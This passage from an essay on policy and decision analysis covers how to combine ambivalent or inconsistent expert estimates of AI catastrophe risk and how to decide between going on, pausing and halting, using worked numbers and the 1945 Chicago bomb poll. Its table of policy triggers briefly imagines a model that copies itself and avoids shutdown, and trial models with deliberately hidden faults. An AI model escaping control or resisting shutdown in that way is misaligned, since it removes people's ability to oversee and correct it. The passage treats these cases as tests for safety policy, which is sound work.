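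The interviewer should first find out whether the expert's two answers are about the same thing. The expert may mean 2 percent if companies cooperate and 20 percent if they race. Those answers don't conflict, and combining them depends on how likely a race is. If she thinks a race is 30 percent likely, her overall estimate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 percent.

If both answers are about the same thing and she can't say which argument is stronger, I think it is better to record "2 to 20 percent", with the argument for each end. Recording only the average, 11 percent, would suggest a settled opinion that she doesn't have. Averaging makes even less sense when she is torn over values, because it would wrongly present her as neutral.

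### Giving less weight to answers that don't add up

An analyst can also use an expert's contradictions to decide how much to trust that expert. Suppose a researcher gives a 4 percent chance that the first AI catastrophe before 2050 will be a deliberate attack, a 5 percent chance that it will be an accident, and a 15 percent chance that it will be either. The last figure should be 9 percent, the sum of the other two.

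The usual way to fix inconsistent answers is to replace them with the closest consistent set. Here that set is 6, 7 and 13 percent, because moving each answer by 2 points is the smallest change that makes them add up. The distance between the two sets is the square root of 0.02² + 0.02² + 0.02², or about 0.035. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) extends ordinary averaging in this way to handle experts who contradict themselves or skip questions.

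Later researchers also used the distance to set weights. One common formula is

weight = e^(−β × distance)

where β sets how severely the analyst punishes contradictions. With β at 10, the researcher above gets a weight of 0.71, compared with 1 for someone perfectly consistent. With β at 100, the weight is 0.03. If a consistent colleague gives 3 percent for either kind of catastrophe, the two of them average 8 percent with equal weights, 7.1 percent with β at 10 and 3.3 percent with β at 100.

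Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, report that coherence weighting improved on equal weights by up to 30 percent. In their two experiments, 58 undergraduates judged linked statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data with a different measure and found that weighting cut the error by up to 21.4 percent. In a puzzle about two species of turtle, which had 2,858 participants, it cut the error by up to 38 percent. On a larger scale, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, improved accuracy by weighting nearly half a million estimates that some 16,000 people made about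 the 2008 US presidential election.

The weights worked in the moon experiments for a reason that doesn't apply to catastrophes. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100, 0 and 100 percent without trying to be consistent, while someone who is guessing will often contradict themselves. Weighting answers by their consistency worked better when the linked statements were far apart, so that guessers couldn't remember their earlier answers. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the way that some people know Armstrong was first. Consistent reasoning was enough to solve the turtle puzzle because the puzzle contained all the information needed to calculate the answer, but we don't have all the information needed to calculate whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

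People can also give consistent answers when they have no idea, by writing 50 percent for a statement and 50 percent for its opposite. To catch them, a survey can ask how likely each of two mutually exclusive statements is, and how likely it is that one or the other is true. Answering 50 percent to all three questions is inconsistent, because the first two answers should add up to the third. Collins and colleagues warn that people who are confident but wrong can still pass. For example, a researcher who answers 0 percent to all three questions would receive full weight.

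The formula also handles small probabilities badly. A sceptic who answers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 percent is out by a factor of two, which is a worse contradiction in relative terms than 4, 5 and 15. But the distance is tiny, so with β at 10 the sceptic's weight is 0.99. On a panel about extinction, the formula would give more weight to people who give low numbers, whether or not they reason well. It would also give less weight to ambivalent experts whose answers vary with the considerations on their minds. It would be better to show experts their contradictions and ask which number they would change.

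### When every member is consistent but the panel is not

Combining the answers can itself also create contradictions. Suppose three experts vote on three statements, and each expert thinks a halt is justified only if the risk is too high and laboratories would obey the halt.

| Expert | The risk is too high | Laboratories would obey a halt | There should be a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
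| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's answers are consistent, yet the panel finds, by two votes to one on each question, that the risk is too high, that laboratories would obey a halt, and that there should be no halt. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Any rule that answers every question, settles each one only by the votes on that question, and treats all members and questions alike will produce inconsistent answers for some combination of consistent members.

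A minister who follows the votes on the two reasons will order a halt that only A wanted. One who follows the vote on the halt itself will refuse it, as most of the panel wants, but won't find a majority for any reason to refuse. Each expert's full row of answers is more useful than either set of votes. B would support a halt if somebody could make the laboratories obey, so a credible inspection scheme might turn the vote to two to one in favour, though it would not persuade C.

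Averages can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one expert thinks a halt is 90 percent likely to hold but would lower the risk by 0.5 points, and another thinks it is 10 percent likely to hold but would lower the risk by 6 points. They expect reductions of 0.45 and 0.6 points. An analyst who averages the inputs first gets a 50 percent chance of a 3.25-point reduction, or about 1.6 points, more than double what either expert expects. The analyst should work out each expert's conclusion before averaging.

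### Asking experts to predict one another

Some methods ask people for their own answer and also for a prediction of what others will say. Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring rule of this kind in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, to reward honesty on questions that nobody can check. The main part of a person's score is

ln(actual share who gave that answer ÷ share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions. If 30 percent of AI researchers support a halt and the group predicted 15 percent, supporters score ln 2 = 0.69, while opponents score ln(70/85) = −0.19.

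The rule relies on people treating their own view as a clue to what others think. A researcher who privately supports a halt tends to expect more support than opponents do, and so expects "support" to be more common than the group predicts. The rule then rewards honest answers, provided the sample is large, the others are honest and everyone started from similar assumptions.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried this on more than 2,000 psychologists in a 2012 study of questionable research practices. They told some participants that an honesty score would determine how much the researchers gave to charity on their behalf. In that group, 22.5 percent admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6 percent of the others. AI researchers who worry about their careers might respond to a similar incentive, though experts who fear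 exposure will care more about anonymity.

The "surprisingly popular" method uses the same two questions to look for the right answer. Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. If 65 percent say yes but the average prediction was 75 percent, "no" is more popular than people expected, so the method chooses it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and found that it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

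The method needs a minority who know the truth and also know that others don't. On extinction, it could easily favor the view of a minority who merely feel misunderstood. If worried researchers think their colleagues are complacent, "high risk" will look surprisingly popular whether or not the risk is high. The opposite error is also possible, since the participants most worried about AI in the 2022 extinction tournament overestimated how worried the others were. And when a recommendation rests on values, there is no correct answer for the method to find. It is still worth asking researchers both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, because a large gap between the two may show that people are keeping quiet.

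### When the answers fall into two camps

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected every project equally. The median answer was the current speed, but only 27 percent chose it, while 35 percent chose a slower speed and 38 percent a faster one. A minister who kept AI at its current pace because it was the median answer would go against the answers of nearly three-quarters of the researchers.

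Probabilities can split in the same way. When worried and sceptical groups argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023, the worried group began with a median of 25 percent and the sceptical group with a median of 0.1 percent. The mean of the two medians is about 12.5 percent, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8 percent. Neither figure describes a typical member of either group.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, illustrate the danger of averaging with a container of water that one expert thinks is freezing and another thinks is boiling. One of them must be right, but a mixture of their views suggests that the water is tepid. The example is a little unfair to averaging, because a mixture of the experts' full probability distributions has one peak at freezing and one at boiling. The tepid water appears only when the analyst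 reduces that mixture to a single temperature, so the example is a good argument against publishing only that temperature.

Their own method keeps a set of possible weightings instead of choosing one. It starts from equal weights and allows every other set of weights within a distance b, where

b = √(sum of (each expert's weight − 1/N)²)

and N is the number of experts. At b = 0, everyone counts equally. At the largest possible value, the analyst considers even the weightings that trust one expert completely. For each b, the analyst reports the best and worst results that any permitted weighting can produce.

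With the five researchers from the start of this section, b = 0.2 means that no researcher can have more than about 38 percent of the weight. The combined risk then ranges from 4.8 to 21.6 percent, around a mean of 13.2. In the earlier example, a halt that removed four-fifths of the risk was worthwhile if the risk exceeded 2.5 percent, so it is worthwhile under every permitted weighting. A halt that removed only a fifth was worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 10 percent, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which researchers the minister believes more.

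Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied the method to 14 experts' forecasts of the cost of solar power in 2030. With the experts weighted equally, the expected net benefit was about $1.4 billion for keeping European research spending constant, $7.8 billion for raising it by half, and $20 billion for doubling it. Doubling would lose $7.35 billion if the most pessimistic expert was right and gain $70.9 billion if the most optimistic was. It was the best choice unless the decision-maker was willing to ignore most of the experts and was also very pessimistic. Raising spending by half, the natural compromise, was never the best choice. Three of the experts disagreed so strongly with the rest that their forecasts alone would have reversed the ranking.

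Athanassoglou and Bosetti accept that nobody can say what the right value of b is. A small value excludes weightings that trust one camp alone, which brings back a middling answer. Readers should also check how a study defines b. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Ambiguity in Expert Elicitation Surveys* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2012), used the square of this distance, so b = 0.1 there allows a much wider range of weightings than b = 0.1 in the later paper. The safest course is to show the results for several values and say where the recommendation changes.

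### A template for reporting a panel's answers

A simpler one-page report is enough for most panels and can preserve information that a single number would lose. Here is one for an imaginary panel of 20 AI researchers, asked about the five-year national halt described earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Chance of a catastrophe before 2050, in percent: 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 40. Median 6, mean 12.4. |
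| Clusters | Eight people at 2 percent or below and eight at 10 percent or above. |
| Reasons | The low group expects slow progress and time to fix problems. The high group expects AI to speed up its own development. Nine of the 20 rated both the benefits and the dangers of continuing as high. |
| Conditions | Four support the national halt. Seven more would support it if China joined. Five oppose it either way and four have no opinion. |
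| Don't know | Four of the 20 gave no probability. Three said nobody could know, and one said the question was outside her field. |

The median of 6 percent falls in a gap where nobody answered, which a reader can see only because the report lists the answers. With hundreds of respondents, a chart would show the gap just as well. An analyst should be cautious about claiming to see clusters in a small panel, since 16 numbers can bunch together by chance. The split is more believable here because the two groups also gave different reasons.

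Only 4 of the 20 experts look like supporters, but as many as 11 could be if their conditions were met. Similarly, if the analyst had dropped the four "don't know" answers without saying so, the minister would not know that a fifth of the panel thought the question unanswerable or beyond them.

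## Deciding on a halt when the experts are torn

In July 1945, a few weeks before Hiroshima, the physicist Arthur Compton requested a poll of scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had helped develop the atomic bomb. Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory, had his section chiefs show people five options for how the United States should use the bomb in the war with Japan. Each person put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled.

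| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest, at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
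| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option is also the most ambiguous. A "military demonstration" could mean a limited strike on a military target, but Kirstein (2001) notes in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* that people often also used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing civilian targets. Some of the 69 may have pictured an isolated naval base and others something close to Hiroshima.

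Later readers added up the options in different ways. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) counts 87 percent for some kind of military use (options 1 to 3) and 72 percent for a demonstration first (options 2 and 3). *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* (Morton, 1990), a US Army history, puts options 2 and 3 together at about two-thirds. Greg Mitchell writes in *On July 4, 1945* that over 80 percent wanted "a demonstration shot only". That figure requires adding options 2, 3 and 4, but options 2 and 3 allow full use afterwards. Only the 11 percent who chose option 4 voted for just a demonstration. When Washington asked Compton for his opinion, he said that his vote was "with the majority" and that the bomb should be used, although no option had a majority.

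Officials had by then largely ruled out a demonstration. On 1 June, a government committee had recommended that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Two weeks later, a panel of four leading physicists saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though it claimed no special competence on political or military questions (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*). Morton lists the practical worries about a demonstration: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners to the announced site, and only two bombs would be ready by August.

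Without a demonstration, the choice was between using the bomb at once and not using it. The 108 people who chose options 2 and 3 had no way to say in the poll which of those they preferred. Support for immediate use could have been as low as 15 percent, if all of them would rather not have used the bomb, or as high as 87 percent.

### When the experts' doubts change the decision

A minister considering a halt to AI research can avoid this gap by working out how large the risk would have to be for each remaining option to be the best. The earlier rule compared a halt only with carrying on, so the minister has to add a pause as a third option.

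Suppose the world is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that continued research will cause a catastrophe unless somebody intervenes. These are invented losses for each combination.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Go on | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 40 | 5 |
| Halt | 10 | 40 |

The pause loses 40 in a dangerous world because research later resumes, though with better precautions. The halt loses 40 in a safe world because people go without useful technology for no reason. If p is the probability that the world is dangerous, the expected losses are:

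- go on: 100p
- pause: 40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 35p
- halt: 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

Going on and pausing are equally good when 100p = 5 + 35p, which gives p of about 8 percent. Pausing and halting are equally good when 5 + 35p = 40 − 30p, which gives p of about 54 percent. Pausing is best for any risk in between.

| Expert's estimate of the risk | Go on | Pause | Halt | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
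| 5% | 5 | 6.75 | 38.5 | Go on |
| 10% | 10 | 8.5 | 37 | Pause |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 34 | Pause |
| 50% | 50 | 22.5 | 25 | Pause |

If one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and another puts it at 50 percent, they are 40 points apart, but the minister should order a pause whichever of them is right. Estimates of 5 and 20 percent differ by only 15 points but support different decisions.

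Further elicitation is therefore worth most in the case of 5 and 20 percent. If the minister trusts both experts equally, the risk is 12.5 percent and the pause is best. Finding out that the expert at 5 percent was right would change the decision and save 1.75. There is an even chance of that, so the finding is worth about 0.9 on average. With experts at 10 and 50 percent, finding out who was right is worth nothing. (One more interview could still matter if it might push the second expert's estimate above 54 percent.)

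Research into the danger itself could greatly reduce the expected loss. When experts put the risk at 10 and 50 percent, the average is 30 percent and the pause has an expected loss of 15.5. A minister who knew whether the technology was dangerous would halt it only if it was, for an expected loss of 3. A minister who doesn't know should spend money on experiments instead of more interviews.

The same approach works for an expert who is torn over values. At a risk of 20 percent, a halt is better than a pause only if the harm from a needless halt is below 12.5. An expert who can't decide whether that harm would be 20 or 60 can stay undecided, because the pause is better either way. But at a risk of 10 percent, the pause is better than going on only if the harm from a needless pause is below about 6.7. If an expert is torn between 3 and 10 for that harm, the minister needs the figure settled,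 because the pause is better than going on at 3 but not at 10.

### Deciding without a probability

Calculating expected loss requires a probability, which torn experts may not be able to give. The result also depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is assumed to be. If every loss in the dangerous world were a hundred times larger, as someone who counts future generations might argue, going on would be best only at probabilities below 0.08 percent, and a halt would be best above 1.2 percent. All four experts in the table would then be arguing for a halt. A minister cannot defend either scale of losses with evidence, and this is the most serious difficulty with using expected loss for catastrophes.

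Minimax regret does not require the probability. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best option in the same world. In the dangerous world, the best option is the halt, which has a loss of 10, so going on has a regret of 100 − 10 = 90. The minister finds the greatest regret for each option and picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Greatest regret |
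|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Pause | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Halt | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The method's answer is to pause, and minimising expected loss gives the same answer for a wide range of risks. But the minister would also pause if the risk were one in a million, losing about 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.0001, and would refuse to halt if the risk were 90 percent. Ignoring probabilities is sensible only when the experts have no idea of the risk, and they usually have some. Oddly, adding a bad option can also change how the method ranks the others. Suppose a fourth option, destroying every data centre, loses 0 in the dangerous world and 90 in the safe one. Its greatest regret is 90, so nobody using this method would choose it, but its presence raises the pause's greatest regret from 30 to 40, the same as the halt's.

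A precautionary rule might require the minister to do whatever works best in a dangerous world if there is a credible chance that the world is dangerous, which here means halting. But a halt can also do terrible harm. If a credible expert thinks that AI would prevent the next pandemic, the same rule also forbids the halt, and the minister has no permitted choice. A milder version, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, doesn't settle the matter in this example because the pause and the halt both have a worst-case loss of 40.

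Expected loss is the best starting point when the experts' estimates all fall well within the range where one option is best, since their exact values hardly matter there. Minimax regret is more useful as a check. If it gives the same answer, as it does for the experts' estimates of 10, 20 and 50 percent, the minister can worry less about how good the probabilities are. If it gives a different answer, the minister needs to ask how much the decision depends on a probability that nobody can test.

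### What a pause can buy

So far the pause has ended on schedule regardless of what anyone learned during it. A reversible pause can be worth more because the minister can use what was learned to decide again at the end. Economists call this extra worth option value.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, a pause causes a loss of 5, and researchers will know by the end of the pause whether it is. The minister will then halt if the technology is dangerous, for a total loss of 15, or continue if it is safe, for a total loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, compared with 12 for the fixed pause and 20 for continuing without a pause.

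If nobody learns anything or improves any precautions, the minister faces the same choice at the end of the pause, having already lost 5. The expected loss of pausing and then going on is 25, so going on at the start would have been better. With these numbers, pausing is better than going on at once if the pause has more than about a 28 percent chance of revealing the truth. Before ordering a pause, a minister should therefore ask which experiments researchers will run during it, and which results would lead to a halt.

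The pause also has an expected loss of 25 if a rival uses the time to catch up and then does what the minister was holding back from doing. The minister may learn that the world is dangerous but can no longer do anything about it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both effects for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause for a year while safety research continues, it falls to 27 percent, and if only the leader pauses, it falls to 29 percent. The two figures are close because the follower gets most of its progress by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A leader that pauses alone for longer than that falls behind.

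In this model, almost all of the pause's benefit comes from safety research. One year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Without it, a pause would only mean living with risky systems for longer. Gan says the percentages are illustrative, and they depend heavily on whether the first country to finish developing very advanced AI makes both countries safe by doing so. If it does, a two-year joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country has finished too, the chance is 79 percent.

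A pause is also harder to reverse than it looks, because research teams break up and a government that has built an inspection agency may be slow to close it. But publishing a dangerous method or releasing a model that anyone can copy is even harder to undo, which is a reason to lean towards waiting when the arguments for and against a pause are otherwise about equally strong.

### When a few experts would go ahead

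Sometimes any one laboratory can act alone, so no minister gets to decide. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if they judge it to be beneficial. Whether anyone takes it then depends on the most optimistic person, who is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

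Suppose that publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory able to publish it has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. With one laboratory, the chance of publication is 10 percent. With five that make their mistakes independently, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and with twenty it is about 88 percent, even if none of them is reckless. If publication required at least three of the five to agree, the chance would fall below 1 percent.

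When two virologists out of twenty say they would go ahead, a minister should not take much reassurance from them. If the work were a bad idea and each expert had a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong, two would still say yes on average. The minister needs to know how many people considered the question, and whether the two have seen evidence that the other eighteen haven't. If they have, the others should look at it before anyone acts.

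Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to some extent to the group instead of acting on their own estimate. One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If the virus research were worth doing and all five laboratories had to approve it, each with a 10 percent error rate, they would block it 41 percent of the time. The argument therefore supports deciding together, but not always stopping. It is also weaker for experts who have read the same few papers, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. If five laboratories always erred together, they would wrongly publish only 10 percent of the time, but a vote among them would not reduce that risk.

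People can also go ahead without misjudging anything. The two AI companies in the earlier example would both rather slow down, but they don't trust each other to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) compares AI developers to two neighbours in a shared house that may be extremely flammable, who each light candles because they expect the other to anyway. Pooling opinions won't help them, because they already agree about the danger.

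### Experts who conflict and experts who are vague

A minister's reaction to uncertain advice depends partly on the form the advice takes. Suppose one expert on a panel puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, while both experts on a second panel say "between 5 and 20 percent". An adviser could summarise either panel as "5 to 20 percent".

The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people generally dislike conflict between experts more than vagueness from each of them. In a later experiment, 130 students in New York saw three pairs of expert forecasts of sea-level rise over 50 years. In the first pair, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In the second, both predicted 10 to 40 inches. In the third, one predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40. All three pairs covered the same overall range, but the students rated the first pair least favourably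 and the second most favourably. For the third pair, the students' own ranges were too narrow compared with the experts', perhaps because the shared value of 25 inches looked like a point of agreement.

Professionals with money at stake share this preference for some risks but not others. Cabantous and colleagues (2011) gave insurers risk estimates from two modelling firms. The insurers tended to charge more for catastrophic risks such as floods when the firms contradicted each other, but more for house fires when the firms agreed on a wide range. Neither study tested ministers or AI risk, but the flood result suggests that disagreement between experts may make decision-makers more cautious about catastrophes even when the spread of the estimates is unchanged.

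Advisers can mislead a minister by making a divided panel look credible, merging its answers into one range, or by making it look hopelessly split, quoting only the two best guesses. People who know little about a subject also tend to blame expert disagreement on incompetence, while better-informed people tend to blame bias. A minister who isn't told why the experts disagree will probably assume one or the other.

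A fair summary includes each expert's best guess and range, how much of the spread is between experts and how much is within each expert's own answer, and what follows for the decision. For the panel that disagrees, an adviser might write: "One expert says 5 percent and would go on. The other says 20 percent and would pause. They differ over whether safety tests can be trusted." For the panel that agrees, the adviser might write: "Both experts think the risk could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, and neither can say more without better tests." The minister should ask the first panel to examine the disputed tests together, and pay for new tests for the second. The summary can go at the top of the reporting template from the previous section.

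### Turning conditions into triggers

An expert who would support a halt only if some condition is met gives a minister a starting point for policy, but officials can easily leave out the condition when they pass the advice on. In June 1945, seven Chicago scientists led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island. Their report accepted that the United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Compton forwarded the report with a covering note that, Kirstein finds, described the scientists as wanting to outlaw the bomb's use and left out their conditions. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, also concludes that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. Another official then told the Secretary of War that the scientists opposed using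 the bomb against any country at that time.

Conditions can also fail because nobody has agreed what would satisfy them. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms "in detail" and Japan had refused them. Eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, who had seen an earlier draft, also wanted Japan warned that refusing would lead to the use of a new weapon. On 26 July, the Allies published terms and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". An official could have argued that this met Szilard's condition, and Szilard could have answered that the terms weren't detailed enough. The Oak Ridge condition was easier to check, and the Allies hadn't met it because they didn't mention a new weapon.

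A trigger is a condition that a government commits in advance to act on, stating what event will count, who will decide whether it has happened, and what must follow by when. Here is how conditions from three imaginary experts could become triggers.

| What the expert says | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd support a pause if AI could escape our control" | An outside evaluator finds that a model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown in a test | Training of more capable models stops within seven days |
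| "Only if our rivals stop too" | Inspectors confirm that the named rivals have stopped | The national pause begins, and ends if inspectors lose access for 30 days |
| "Until we can test these systems properly" | Two independent teams find the faults deliberately hidden in trial models | Research resumes in stages |

Agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a pause, like asking experts beforehand what would change their minds, makes the evidence harder to dismiss when it arrives. Once a model has escaped in a test, its developer will have strong reasons to call the test unrealistic. It is just as important to agree on the conditions for restarting, because without them a pause can quietly become a halt that its more hesitant supporters never wanted.

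Getting experts to agree on a list of conditions is hard. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event that tried to specify when it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition was that the resulting AI would not send out space probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different futures in mind, with some imagining an AI that was a better hacker and others an AI whose reasoning no human could follow. A group like this should first agree on which future each condition is for, since a condition about computer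 security may be adequate for the first kind of AI but useless for the second.

Triggers also go out of date, because computers keep getting more powerful during a pause. In Gan's model, a rival that cheats at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts cheating a year later needs only 8.6 months. If the rule gives inspectors a year to detect cheating, they could take ten months to catch the second rival, which would comply with the rule but be too late. Any agreement should therefore set dates for revising its triggers. This is also a reason to build the means of slowing down before anyone needs them, as the AI company employees asked in July 2026.

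### Who should have to prove their case

Experts' ambivalence can be read as a reason for caution. If a bridge's builders were torn over whether it would stand, it would stay closed to traffic while they decided. AI researchers have built careers on the technology, which gives them an incentive to continue, so their judgment carries more weight when they see strong reasons to stop. A catastrophe would also harm people who never agreed to the risk.

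The opposite reading is that ambivalence gives a government no mandate to stop. A torn expert also sees strong reasons to continue, so a minister who orders a halt because of that expert's fears is acting on only half of the expert's view. Patients who die waiting for a treatment didn't agree to that risk either. The bridge comparison is also partly unfair, because travellers can usually take another road, while there may be no other way to get some of the benefits of AI.

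The experts' ambivalence is compatible with both readings, so a government also needs to decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if neither can prove its case. Developers are the natural candidates for any specific and irreversible step, such as releasing a model that could help someone make a virus. They have the test results, they expect to profit, and others will bear much of the harm. But they should only have to prove things that evidence could establish. No evidence could establish that AI in general is safe, so requiring developers to prove it would amount to a permanent halt.

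People who want an indefinite halt should also have to show that laboratories would obey it and that it would remove a good part of the risk, and to say what would end it. A short pause with a research plan needs less proof because a mistaken pause does less harm. With the losses used above, developers would have to show that the risk was below about 8 percent to avoid a pause, and supporters of a halt would have to show that it was above about 54 percent. An expert who can't choose between 10 and 50 percent has given the minister no case for a halt but a good case for a pause, as long as somebody will use the time for research and rivals won't use it to get ahead.
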